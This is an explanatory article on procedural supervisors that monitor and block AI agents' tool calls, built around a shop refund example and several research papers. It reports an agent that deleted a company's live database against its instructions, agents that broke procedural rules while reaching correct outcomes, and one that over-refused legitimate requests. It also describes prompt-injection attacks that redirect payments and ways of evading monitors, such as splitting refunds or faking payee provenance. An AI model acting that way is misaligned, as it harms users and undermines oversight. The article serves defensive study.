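# Designing software supervisors that constrain AI procedures rather than judge moral questions

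## What a software supervisor is and where it sits

A software supervisor is a program that watches an AI system at work and permits its actions, blocks them or passes them to a person. Such programs have become relevant because AI models now read mailboxes, edit shared documents and move money. A procedural supervisor is deliberately limited to checking whether the AI system kept to a set procedure, such as getting approval before making a payment. It leaves people to judge whether the payment was right.

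### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs ordinary software around it to act. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a particular piece of software with particular arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then makes another request or gives a final answer. A model that works in this way is called an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop in its coding product in much the same way. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for some failing tests to be fixed, and the model first calls for a test run and receives output showing three failures. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for the Copilot command-line tool and adds that on every pass the model receives the full history of the session, including all earlier tool calls and results. This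 matters for supervision because a misleading line in one result can influence every later call.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, observe that a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through the tool calls it issues. A program between the model and its tools can therefore stop almost any action the agent might take, but not what it writes. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on agents, 82% of the attacks their supervisor missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others worked through its written reply.

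Consider a shop that uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools: it can look up an order, check the shop's refund policy, issue a refund and send an email. The shop sets two rules, which follow an example in the same paper: no refund before an approval, and no refund above $42. The approval comes from the policy tool, which compares the order with the shop's written terms. An ordinary session might leave this record:

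| Step | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message from customer | The lamp in order 1187 arrived broken; she wants her money back |
| 2 | Tool call | Look up order 1187 |
| 3 | Result | One lamp, $38, delivered four days ago |
| 4 | Tool call | Check the refund policy for order 1187 |
| 5 | Result | Approved |
| 6 | Tool call | Issue a refund of $38 on order 1187 |
| 7 | Result | Payment sent |
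| 8 | Tool call | Email the customer a confirmation |
| 9 | Result | Email sent |

A trace is an ordered record of what went into the agent, what it called and what came back. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) treats the trace as all of an agent's observable behaviour. Its monitors read only the trace and have no access to the model's internal reasoning.

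### Two questions about one refund

The trace in the table shows that this refund was approved and within the limit. The approval is at step 5, the refund follows at step 6, and $38 is less than $42. Checking this requires no opinion about the lamp or the customer, and two programs written by different teams should agree on the result. The shop's two requirements are procedural rules, meaning that they govern how the agent does something and that a program can decide from recorded events whether they were met.

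A procedural supervisor does not try to decide whether this customer deserves a refund. The trace contains her message but not the lamp, so the supervisor cannot use it to check whether she is telling the truth. Even if everyone could see that the lamp was broken, people could disagree about the refund. For example, the shop might accept returns for 30 days, and she might write on day 33 because she has been in hospital. The shop's managers settled part of this question when they wrote the terms, and their staff have to settle the rest.

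The two answers can differ. An agent may pay a deserving customer without waiting for approval, or follow every rule and pay a customer who lied. Xiao and colleagues measured how often agents reach the right outcome while breaking rules on τ²-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests under a written policy. They scored 4,464 recorded sessions for both outcome and compliance with 37 rules. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the business domain, but it broke at least one rule during those attempts on every task. Much of the gap came from a single rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks on which all four attempts were correct and compliant rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. A procedural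 verdict therefore establishes that an agent broke a rule, but not how much the breach mattered.

### The monitor and the enforcer

A supervisor has two parts. The monitor reads the trace and gives a verdict, and the enforcer acts on that verdict. Suppose the policy tool has approved a refund and the agent then proposes to pay $50. The monitor finds that the approval is on record but the amount is over the limit, so the enforcer blocks the call before it reaches the payment system. An enforcer can also substitute a safer call or escalate to staff. In Xiao and colleagues' system, the model receives the refusal as a short message, for instance that it must check the policy first, so the agent can try to correct itself.

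Engineers distinguished monitoring from enforcement well before AI agents existed. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), monitoring compares a system's events with a specification, and enforcement prevents the system from departing from it. Because the two are separate, a team can run a monitor alone for a month to see what an enforcer would have blocked.

A supervisor's position in the loop determines what it can do. Before a tool call, it has the tool's name and arguments but not the result, and only at this point can it prevent the action. By the time the result comes back, a refund has already been paid. The supervisor can still keep the result from the model, which is useful when the result contains text planted by an attacker, but as Xiao and colleagues note, suppressing a result does not undo the effects of the tool that produced it. After the session, the supervisor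 can't prevent anything, but it has the complete trace and can find omissions. For example, if the shop requires a confirmation email after each refund, a missing email is definitely a violation only once the session is over. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, assigns debugging, audit and recovery to this last position.

Commercial products already expose these positions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has "hooks" that automatically run a developer's own program before and after nearly every tool call, when a user submits a prompt, and at the start and end of a session. The program receives a description of the event and may return a decision. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar technique, call interception, in which a wrapper around a software library catches each call on its way in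 or out. Call interception requires few changes to the rest of the system, but the wrapper has access only to what passes into or out of the library.

In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) argues against relying on rules in the model's instructions instead of a supervisor, because this puts the control and the actor in the same place. Lambert, a developer, built a personal assistant in which the surrounding software holds every call that could change data until the user confirms it, so the model cannot execute such a call directly.

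Xiao and colleagues tested the same point on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit operating procedures that permit some requested actions and forbid others. With no procedure, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks and correctly held back on 32% of the forbidden ones. With the procedure added to its instructions, it held back on 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones, because it also refused legitimate requests. With an external supervisor, it completed 90% of the permitted tasks and held back on 98% of the forbidden ones. A weaker model held back on only 45% of the forbidden tasks with written instructions, but on 98% with the supervisor. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and their system grew out of its software. The benchmark's procedures are also easy to convert into rules,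 so an organisation with vaguer policies would probably benefit less.

### False positives and false negatives

A supervisor can block a valid refund or allow an invalid one. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows. Either rate is easy to lower alone, since a supervisor can avoid all false negatives by blocking every action, or all false positives by blocking none.

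Kekatos and colleagues show how badly missed attacks and false alarms can trade off. They replayed recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and other material that an agent reads. Their five general rules each required an earlier approval for one class of risky action, such as payments or deletions. Measured by whole sessions rather than single actions, the rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks, a false negative rate of about 30%, and on 29.3% of 123 harmless sessions. In the banking sessions, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless sessions. The recordings contained no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved. Kekatos and colleagues consider rules with this error rate fit for sorting cases for human review, not for blocking.

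Even low error rates can cause problems when violations are rare. Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day and ten of them break a rule. A supervisor with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% blocks nine of the ten, along with about ten of the 990 legitimate refunds. More than half of the refunds it blocks are therefore legitimate.

### Why the need is pressing

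Agents can now take irreversible actions faster than people can review them. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News article, reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live customer database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting the storage volume that held the data at Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, the deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation. The disruption lasted some 30 hours, and Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups.

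Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported for Euronews that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands without the user's explicit approval. No program outside the model enforced this rule. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, emphasized instead that the agent held an access token with full permissions and used an old interface that lacked the company's usual delay on deletions. These explanations are compatible, and both concern procedure. A program could have checked for the user's confirmation without judging whether deleting the volume was a sensible repair.

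Lambert claims that holding such calls for approval would have stopped the deletion. That seems right only if the agent had no other way to reach the hosting provider, and an agent with an unrestricted token may well have one.

A person can approve every action of one assistant with one owner, but this approach does not scale easily. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported in August that enterprises will soon deploy thousands of agents and that human review of their actions is not always advisable. With a procedural supervisor, people instead write the rules in advance and review only the cases that the rules send to them.

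### Where the methods come from

The most direct source is runtime verification, the study of how to check a running program against a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a language with exact meaning. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor that follows an execution step by step and returns one of three verdicts: the requirement holds, it fails, or the events so far are not enough to decide. Model checking, an older technique, instead explores every possible behaviour of a model of the system in advance. Large systems have too many states to explore this way, and nobody has a reliable model of an AI agent. Runtime verification needs only the execution itself, but it covers only the executions that occur. According to Ahrendt and colleagues, the field formed around a workshop that began in 2001 and became an annual conference in 2010.

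Runtime verification usually guards against a program that may be faulty, while AI control uses safety measures meant to hold even if the supervised model works against them. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a paper on auditing agents' records, traces the "trusted monitoring" of agents to work on AI control by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that developers have reason to trust reads the work of a stronger, untrusted model. Researchers test such monitors on benchmarks like SHADE-Arena, where the agent has a harmful side task and the monitor has to catch it. *Write Once, Check Many* distinguishes this from checking compliance with an organisation's rules, because a sabotage monitor answers the same fixed question about every trace. Developers can still test a procedural supervisor against an agent that tries to get around its rules. For example, the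 agent could pay out $80 by issuing two $40 refunds, each within the shop's limit.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that the supervisor could not do or judge unaided. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the problem under that name in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where they considered how to train a system when properly checking its work takes too many resources to do often. Later proposals include debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Procedural rules avoid part of this difficulty, since confirming that an approval came before a refund takes no skill in assessing refunds. But if an agent is allowed to change only the billing system and submits a thousand lines of code, a supervisor less capable than the agent may be unable to tell whether the change stays in scope.

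## Deciding which questions the supervisor may answer

The shop in the refund example had already chosen rules that a program can easily check. A designer starting from scratch could have the supervisor judge the agent's actions morally, for example by deciding whether a refusal is fair, or have it check only whether the agent followed procedure.

### The case for a supervisor that judges morally

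In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed drones. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It stores a list of prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and a list of obligations to attack. An attack can go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to bystanders and compares that harm with the military value of the target.

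In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the strike because cemeteries count as cultural property. In another, the governor found a way to hit a convoy without damaging a nearby hospital or apartment building, and permitted the strike although people in a parked taxi might die. Weighing lives against a military gain is a moral judgement by any ordinary standard. The governor made that judgement with a table that sets five levels of military necessity against four levels of collateral damage, using values that Arkin's group invented for the demonstration.

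Other designers would take the moral standard from the user. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) called for "AI guardians", AI programs that oversee other AI systems. They argued that no person can keep track of a system that keeps learning after its release. Several of their guardians would uphold the law, including one that stops a self-driving car from learning to speed. For moral choices that a community leaves to individuals, such as giving to charity, they proposed "ethics bots". An ethics bot would infer a person's moral preferences from public information and the person's own computers, and use them to guide that person's machines. It might direct a financial program to invest only in green companies. This could suit an investment account with one owner, but a refund affects both the shop and the customer, and a bot that learned from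 the shop owner's past conduct would learn any meanness in it too.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) address what they call the flattening problem. In most AI agents, a single function determines both what would achieve the goal and what is permissible, so nobody can inspect or correct the moral part separately. Their design, GRACE, separates the two. A Moral Module derives the permissible types of action from explicit reasons, some of which take priority over others. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, picks the most effective action within those limits. A Guard then checks the chosen action and blocks it if it falls outside them. A Moral Advisor, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, corrects the reasons case by case.

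Jahn and colleagues use an AI therapist as their running example. A patient writes about going to the park to self-harm. At first the module's reasons cover only protecting private data and following the patient's wishes, so the program keeps the patient's location private and takes no action. The Moral Advisor objects that the program should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the module gains a new reason that outranks privacy. Jahn and colleagues argue that no set of rules written in advance could cover everything that comes up in therapy.

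A related argument is that harm often comes from what a message means. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp gets an email that confirms her refund "on this occasion" and adds that the shop keeps a list of people who complain. The approval, the amount and the confirmation are all in order. A person would recognise the threat, but a check on the sequence of tool calls would find nothing wrong, as with most of the attacks that Xiao and colleagues' supervisor missed.

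This is a real advantage of moral judgement, but GRACE does not yet provide it. Something must first recognise the patient's message as a sign of danger, and formal logic cannot do that alone. If the patient also asks the agent not to intervene, the reasons conflict and no priority resolves the conflict. The Decision-Making Module, the agent under supervision, then makes the choice. In the same example, the Guard checks whether the agent is about to call an emergency number, which an ordinary procedural rule could also do. Two proof-of-concept implementations exist, but Jahn and colleagues have not yet measured how reliable the full design is or how much it slows the agent down.

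### The case for checking procedure

If a procedural supervisor blocks a refund because the customer's order has no approval on record, the shop can tell her exactly that. She can then show that the approval exists or ask someone to grant it. If a model had instead rated the refund as unfair to other customers, she would have to dispute a rating. Jahn and colleagues also want this kind of contestability, and they list its absence as a fault of flattened designs. A procedural supervisor provides it with a much simpler mechanism.

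Procedure also lets people work together when they disagree about what is right. One of the shop's managers might want to believe every customer, while another suspects that many of them lie. They may never settle this, but both can agree to let a named colleague decide the doubtful claims and write down the reasons. The agreement can break down if the colleague always sides with one manager, because the other will soon stop seeing the procedure as fair.

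Another advantage is that the supervisor needs to understand less. Spielberg and Azaria (2021) make this argument in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* for a system in which an agent asks a human operator's permission only for critical actions. They define an action's criticality as a number from 0 to 1 that measures its potential harm. A sceptic might reply that estimating harm takes as much intelligence as aligning an agent with human values, so the proposal would only replace one problem with another that is just as hard.

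Spielberg and Azaria have the model score an action's potential harm, so every truly harmful action should score high, but harmless ones may too. Adding detergent to the laundry can score as high as adding it to a salad, because detergent is dangerous. Sending a secret military report to "B.M." scores high whether B.M. is a colleague or an enemy agent, so the model does not have to determine which. The operator can also list people and objects that always require permission, to cover dangers that are not evident from any single word, such as putting a baby on a freezing balcony.

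To set the threshold for asking, several people label each action in a sample as requiring permission or not, and the majority decides. The designer chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and sets the threshold as high as possible while at least 95% of the actions that require permission still score above it. If the sample contains 200 such actions, up to ten of them would go ahead without a question.

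Spielberg and Azaria did not build a criticality model in this paper. They show that building one is easier than aligning values, but it may still be hard. Part of their reasoning is out of date, since current language models can tell a salad from laundry. But deciding whether to refer an action to a person still takes less knowledge than deciding whether the action is right. The refund agent may not need a model for this, because it uses separate tools to pay money and look up orders, and the shop can treat every payment as critical. Staff will then see many harmless requests.

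Etzioni and Etzioni make a similar point with a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the electrical system it protects but quite reliable. The comparison holds where danger shows up in something simple, like a current or a payment, but fails for the threatening email. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, compare the "governor modules" of science fiction with designs in computer science. They note that a module that only answers yes or no to proposed actions needs less processing than one that evaluates every possible action before the agent chooses. However, because the simpler module is separate from the rest of the system, someone may be able to remove or hack it.

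### Moral choices inside procedural rules

The main objection to procedural supervision is that it only hides the moral judgement. People chose the $42 limit and decided that the policy tool's approval was enough. The supervisor then applies these choices to every customer without anyone reconsidering them.

Even a rule based on a single number can leave many decisions to the person who encodes it. *Strict-ish liability*, a 2013 post on an Oxford University ethics blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits, using the same readings from a car on an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The programmers, who had no training in law, had to decide, for instance, whether a stretch of continuous speeding was one offence or many.

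The shop's limit has the same gap. "No refund above $42" could apply to each payment, each order or each customer, and if it applies to each payment, an agent can get around it by splitting a refund. Two teams can expect to reach the same procedural verdicts only once someone has fully defined the terms, which managers seldom do when they first write a policy.

A program can also make a rule harsher by enforcing it exactly. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers write some laws on the unspoken assumption that officials will be lenient and use discretion. Perfect enforcement removes that leniency. The paper divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and proposes that anyone who automates one of these should preserve human judgement in another. In the shop, a clerk might have quietly accepted a return on day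 33. A supervisor that enforces the 30-day limit prevents this unless staff can grant exceptions.

The objection refutes the claim that procedural supervision is neutral. It is a much weaker argument for moral supervisors, because they depend on the same kind of choices. Arkin's group filled in the table of acceptable damage, and GRACE's Moral Advisor decides which reasons take priority. With procedural rules, others can at least find the choice. An auditor can read the $42 limit, ask who set it and see what would happen if it were $60.

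Being easy to inspect carries a risk, though. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes an explicit layer of probabilistic reasoning that people can examine and correct, but warns that institutions may give structured, auditable records more authority than a language model's bare answer. This makes bad choices in the structure more serious. A manager may be less likely to question a refusal that comes with a neat record of the rule and the evidence. The paper's governance questions also apply to the shop: who specifies the structure, under what authority, and how do experts resolve their disagreements? The shop can respond by storing the author, reason and review date with each rule, and by telling customers when a rule that affects them changes.

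### What a value loses when it becomes a rule

The "glass-box" approach makes these choices explicit. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, begin with a value, interpret it as norms, and turn the norms into requirements on a system's inputs and outputs. A monitor can then check the requirements without access to the system's internals. The interpretation consists of statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In their example, where an AI system decides on mortgages for a bank, asking customers only for information they already give to the tax agency counts as respecting their privacy.

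Fairness is harder because it has several meanings. Between the bank and a customer, it might mean granting a loan if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. Between customers, it might mean making the same decision for people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by at most $100 and whose loans differ by at most $5,000. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that bias comes in through this definition of similar customers. For example, if the bank considers expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs.

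A requirement can also fit the value badly. A cap on interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate becomes very difficult to keep when that rate falls to zero, while a cap set two percentage points above it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. The monitor establishes only that the system kept to one interpretation of fairness, so Aler Tubella and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that a system which stays inside the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value. A customer who rejects that interpretation has little reason to accept the monitor's verdict.

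SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules address the same problem, mainly for robots that work near people. Ethicists, lawyers and other experts work out the rules together and write them in a fixed form, which requires a certain response to an event unless a stated condition holds. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, give an example for a firefighting drone. When an operator starts the camera, the drone sounds an alarm. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead, to avoid sounding the alarm at someone who is probably a firefighter. If the temperature is also above 35°C, neither duty applies, because the rule treats the heat as evidence of a fire, although hot weather alone could meet that condition.

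The temperature is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) makes choosing proxies an explicit step in writing SLEEC rules. One of its rules concerns a home-care robot that finds its user on the floor. The robot must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call during that time. Assent is the proxy for the user's autonomy. However, the robot is meant for people with mild cognitive impairments, and the rule blocks the call even when the user refuses out of confusion.

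Software can find some faults in a set of SLEEC rules. In this case it found a conflict with another rule, which requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds soon after the user has refused help, the robot cannot obey both. Other checks look for insufficiency, where the rules fail to prevent a known harm, and for over-restrictiveness, where they block something the robot needs to do. But people must first list the harms and necessary functions, so these checks cannot reveal a harm that nobody thought of. Calinescu and colleagues accept that the process may not produce a stable set of rules, and regard stopping the project as a valid outcome in that case.

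Yes-or-no conditions also ignore differences of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) consider a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. If the user is also highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. They replace both conditions with scores between 0 and 1. A user might give a shirt 0.4 and trousers 0.5, and decide that a total of at least 0.8 counts as dressed. A shirt and trousers together would meet that threshold, but a hat and one sock, at 0.23, would not. The robot would estimate distress from heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, taking age into account. Such scores follow everyday language more closely than a yes or no, but someone still has to choose the numbers, and the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed.

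### Sorting the refund agent's requirements

The shop can sort its requirements by asking three questions. The first is whether anyone would act on a breach. If not, the requirement needs no rule. The second is whether two members of staff would reach the same verdict if they had all the facts and an agreed definition. If not, a person should decide. The third is whether the trace contains the facts they would use. If so, the supervisor can decide. Otherwise, the shop has to record more. The second question is easy to test by giving two people the same 20 past sessions and comparing their answers.

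| Requirement | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before an approval for the same order | Decidable from the trace | The trace shows both events and the order number |
| No single refund above $42 | Decidable from the trace | The amount is part of the tool call |
| No more than $42 in total on one order | Decidable if more is recorded | Earlier sessions may include other refunds |
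| Refund only to the card that paid | Decidable if more is recorded | The order lookup returns no payment details |
| Treat similar customers alike | Decidable if more is recorded | The check needs decisions about many customers and a definition of "similar" |
| Refund only goods that arrived broken | Human judgement | A photo helps, but people may disagree about what it proves |
| Extend the 30-day limit in cases of hardship | Human judgement | Staff have to weigh circumstances that the terms do not cover |
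| Do not pressure the customer | Human judgement | Whether a message is pressure depends on its wording and the situation |
| Never write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn | No rule | A program can check this, but a breach harms nobody |
| Care sincerely about the customer | No rule | No record could settle it |

Some of these entries depend on the shop. A shop whose software mishandles turns that combine a message with a tool call has reason to keep the rule against them, but in most shops the rule would only produce a long list of trivial violations.

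The entry on similar customers is provisional. As in the mortgage example, the supervisor can't judge this requirement from one session, and managers must first define similarity. If they can't agree whether a loyal customer and a new one are similar, the requirement goes back to human judgement.

The supervisor still has work to do when a person makes the judgement. If a customer writes on day 33 because she has been in hospital, a member of staff decides whether this counts as hardship. The supervisor checks that someone with the authority to make exceptions approved this one before the agent paid. The decision stays on record in case another customer later asks for the same treatment.

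"Do not pressure the customer" is harder because the agent might break it in a single polite sentence. The shop can separate out the parts that a program can check. For example, it might let the agent offer store credit only once, and only after an email has told the customer that she can have her money back. These rules would stop an agent from repeating the offer until she gives in, but they would miss the email about the list of people who complain, and they might block a second offer that she had asked for. Staff can look for both kinds of error by reading a sample of conversations, including some in which the supervisor found no violation.

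Slocombe and Dennis distinguish a governor that lists permitted actions from one that lists prohibited actions, and listing permitted actions gives the shop a stricter option. A list of prohibited phrases will always be incomplete, since there are endless ways to put pressure on someone. The shop could instead let the agent send only messages that staff have written in advance, with blanks for the order number and the amount. Staff would judge the wording once, when they write it, and the supervisor would only check that each email matches an approved text. The agent could not answer a question nobody had foreseen, and would have to pass that customer to a person.

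## Choosing what the supervisor must observe

Suppose a shop wants refunds to go only to the card that paid, but its order lookup returns no payment details and its refund tool takes a card number as an argument. The trace is the same whether that card belongs to the customer or to a thief, so a supervisor that reads only the trace must allow both refunds or block both. The shop has to change what it records, because rewording the rule would not help.

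### The observability condition

Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, worked out when a supervisor can enforce a rule with incomplete information. Their work is part of supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering that describes a machine or network as a sequence of separate events, such as a part arriving or a motor failing. A supervisor can prevent some events and observe some events, and the two groups may differ. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) still defines such a supervisor as a function whose only input is the observed part of the history. As Schmidt notes in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, two histories with the same observation must therefore lead to the same decision.

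Let p(s) be what remains of a history s after removing every event that the supervisor cannot observe. Suppose that two permitted histories s and s′ have p(s) = p(s′), and that the supervisor could prevent an event σ that could happen after either. The desired behaviour is observable if, in every such case, it allows σ after both histories or after neither. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1989) give a theorem that a supervisor enforcing exactly the desired behaviour exists only if that behaviour is both observable and controllable. Controllable means that the supervisor never has to prevent an event outside its power.

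When observability fails, the designer can add an observation or accept a supervisor that is too strict or too lax. Ramadge and Wonham describe a one-way track with four sections, where two vehicles must never occupy the same section together. No detector registers a vehicle passing from the first section to the second. The supervisor they compute therefore keeps the second vehicle in the station until the first has reached the last section. With another detector, the second vehicle could sometimes start earlier. In a software supervisor, adding a field to the trace is equivalent to adding a detector.

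### Two transfers with the same three calls

Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the problem with two banking sessions from AgentDojo. In each, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless session, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the lookup returns the supplier's account number among earlier payees, and the money goes to that account. In the other, an attacker has planted a payment instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. A supervisor that reads only the names of the calls gets the same record from both sessions. The sessions differ in the payee's provenance, meaning where the account number came from.

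To test how useful such information is, they converted recorded sessions from published benchmarks into streams of typed events, such as "payment" or "approval", and ran them through MonPoly, an existing program that checks events against rules about order, time and data. Their five general rules covered deletions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. The rules fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, the 70.1% mentioned earlier. They also fired on the harmful last step of 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) in STAC, a benchmark of attacks that cause harm by combining calls that look harmless individually. DejaVu, an independently developed monitor, flagged the same 347, so a bug in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the result.

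These rates are little evidence of whether checking approvals helps. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a list of risky words would have caught the same attacks and raised the same false alarms, on 29.3% of harmless sessions.

Labelling the events correctly took some care. The conversion program recognised approvals by fragments of a tool's name, including "ack" for "acknowledge". Because "Slack" also contains "ack", the program counted 595 calls that added or removed users of the Slack messaging service as approvals, which stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the session. Correcting this and some related errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. In a live supervisor, the same mistake would have let attacks through. It is safer for developers to declare what kind of action each tool performs than for a program to guess from the name.

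Kekatos and colleagues then narrowed the payment rule so that it fires only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. By itself, the general rule had fired on 44% of harmless banking sessions, and the narrower rule fired on 24%. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample had only 25 harmless banking sessions, so false alarms dropped from 11 to six, but the change removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless sessions pooled from many models. A similar rule for email, which fires only when the recipient is missing from the user's contacts, cut false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. A false alarm rate of 24% is still far too high for automatic blocking, though an unfamiliar payee might be a good reason to ask the user.

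If a monitor checks provenance but accepts account details from text that outsiders can write, an attacker can make a new payee look familiar. The first version of the rule had this weakness. Kekatos and colleagues restored the check by trusting a value only if a lookup issued by the agent had returned it. This defeated the attacks they tested without changing detection or false alarms. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still supply a false value.

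Matching values also fails when the agent has calculated the value. If an order contains two lamps at $19 each, the total of $38 may not appear in any lookup. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes AuthorityFlow, which lists the facts behind each argument of a tool call and links each fact to the passage that supports it. It keeps the intermediate steps, so an agent cannot justify a value merely because the same string occurs somewhere in the session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes a related system, Agent-Sentry, which builds a graph of where values came from and checks whether sensitive arguments derive from untrusted sources. Reconstructing how a value was derived can require interpretation, but the shop can avoid most of it by having the order system return the refundable total.

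### What a missing field costs

Kekatos and colleagues also measured what each kind of information contributes. They removed everything but the action from the AgentDojo banking sessions, then restored one kind of information at a time.

| Recorded in the trace | What the rule can require | Successful attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | An approval before any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
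| Also the payee | A payee already in the account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also a trustworthy source for the payee | A payee that a real lookup returned | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approvals | An approval for this particular payment | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Also time and system state | A recent approval | Not measurable | Not measurable |

In tests on recorded attacks, adding a trustworthy source seems to make no difference, because the attackers were trying to deceive the agent, not the monitor. A team that ran only these tests could conclude that the source was useless and drop it.

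The last two rows are blank because none of the 1,545 sessions contained an approval or a timestamp. In AgentDojo the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. STAC's users write 2.6 messages on average, but only 0.6% of its sessions contain permission before the harmful step.

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark and the predecessor of τ²-bench, is different. Its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and its users write about seven messages per session. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded sessions. They could not measure detection there, because τ-bench contains no attacks. Still, the comparison shows that an approval field is useless unless the procedure includes a moment at which someone can approve. The refund agent has this problem with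 hardship cases. Its policy tool can approve ordinary refunds, but until the shop gives staff a way to approve an exception, the supervisor has no exception to check.

Recording more fields does not help when the harm lies in what a message means. R-Judge is a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and many of the unsafe ones involve leaked secrets, false information or bad advice. The five rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so a firing is only weak evidence of danger. Better records would also not help with the email about a list of people who complain, because the trace already contains the email's full text.

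### Twelve fields and the rules that need them

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. Each makes some rule checkable, as these examples for the refund agent show.

| Field | What it records | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | When the event happened | An approval expires after 24 hours |
| Actor | Which person or program acted | Only a manager may approve an exception |
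| Tool | The software that the agent called | The agent may use only its four tools |
| Action | The kind of act, such as a payment | Every payment needs approval, whichever tool makes it |
| Object | What the action affects | The approval must be for the same order |
| Recipient | Who receives the money or data | Refund only to the card that paid |
| Source | Where a value came from | Card details must come from the order lookup |
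| Approval ID | Which approval covers the action | One approval covers one refund |
| Session ID | The session in which the event occurred | An approval from one conversation is not valid in another |
| State before | The relevant facts before the action | No refund on an order already refunded in full |
| State after | The same facts afterwards | The balance must change by exactly the approved amount |
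| Trust domain | Whether outsiders can write to the source | No card details from a customer's message |

Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action, and some record the object and the recipient. They lack timestamps, approval IDs, session IDs, system state and trust domains, even though the software around the agent could record all of these with little overhead at the moment of the call. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules about time. In one, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the rule language can express a time limit, but it doesn't measure how often real agents would break one.

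The list has no field for an amount, although another of their proposed rules ties an approval to an exact payee and amount. The shop needs an amount field for its $42 limit.

### Messages, results, network traffic and system state

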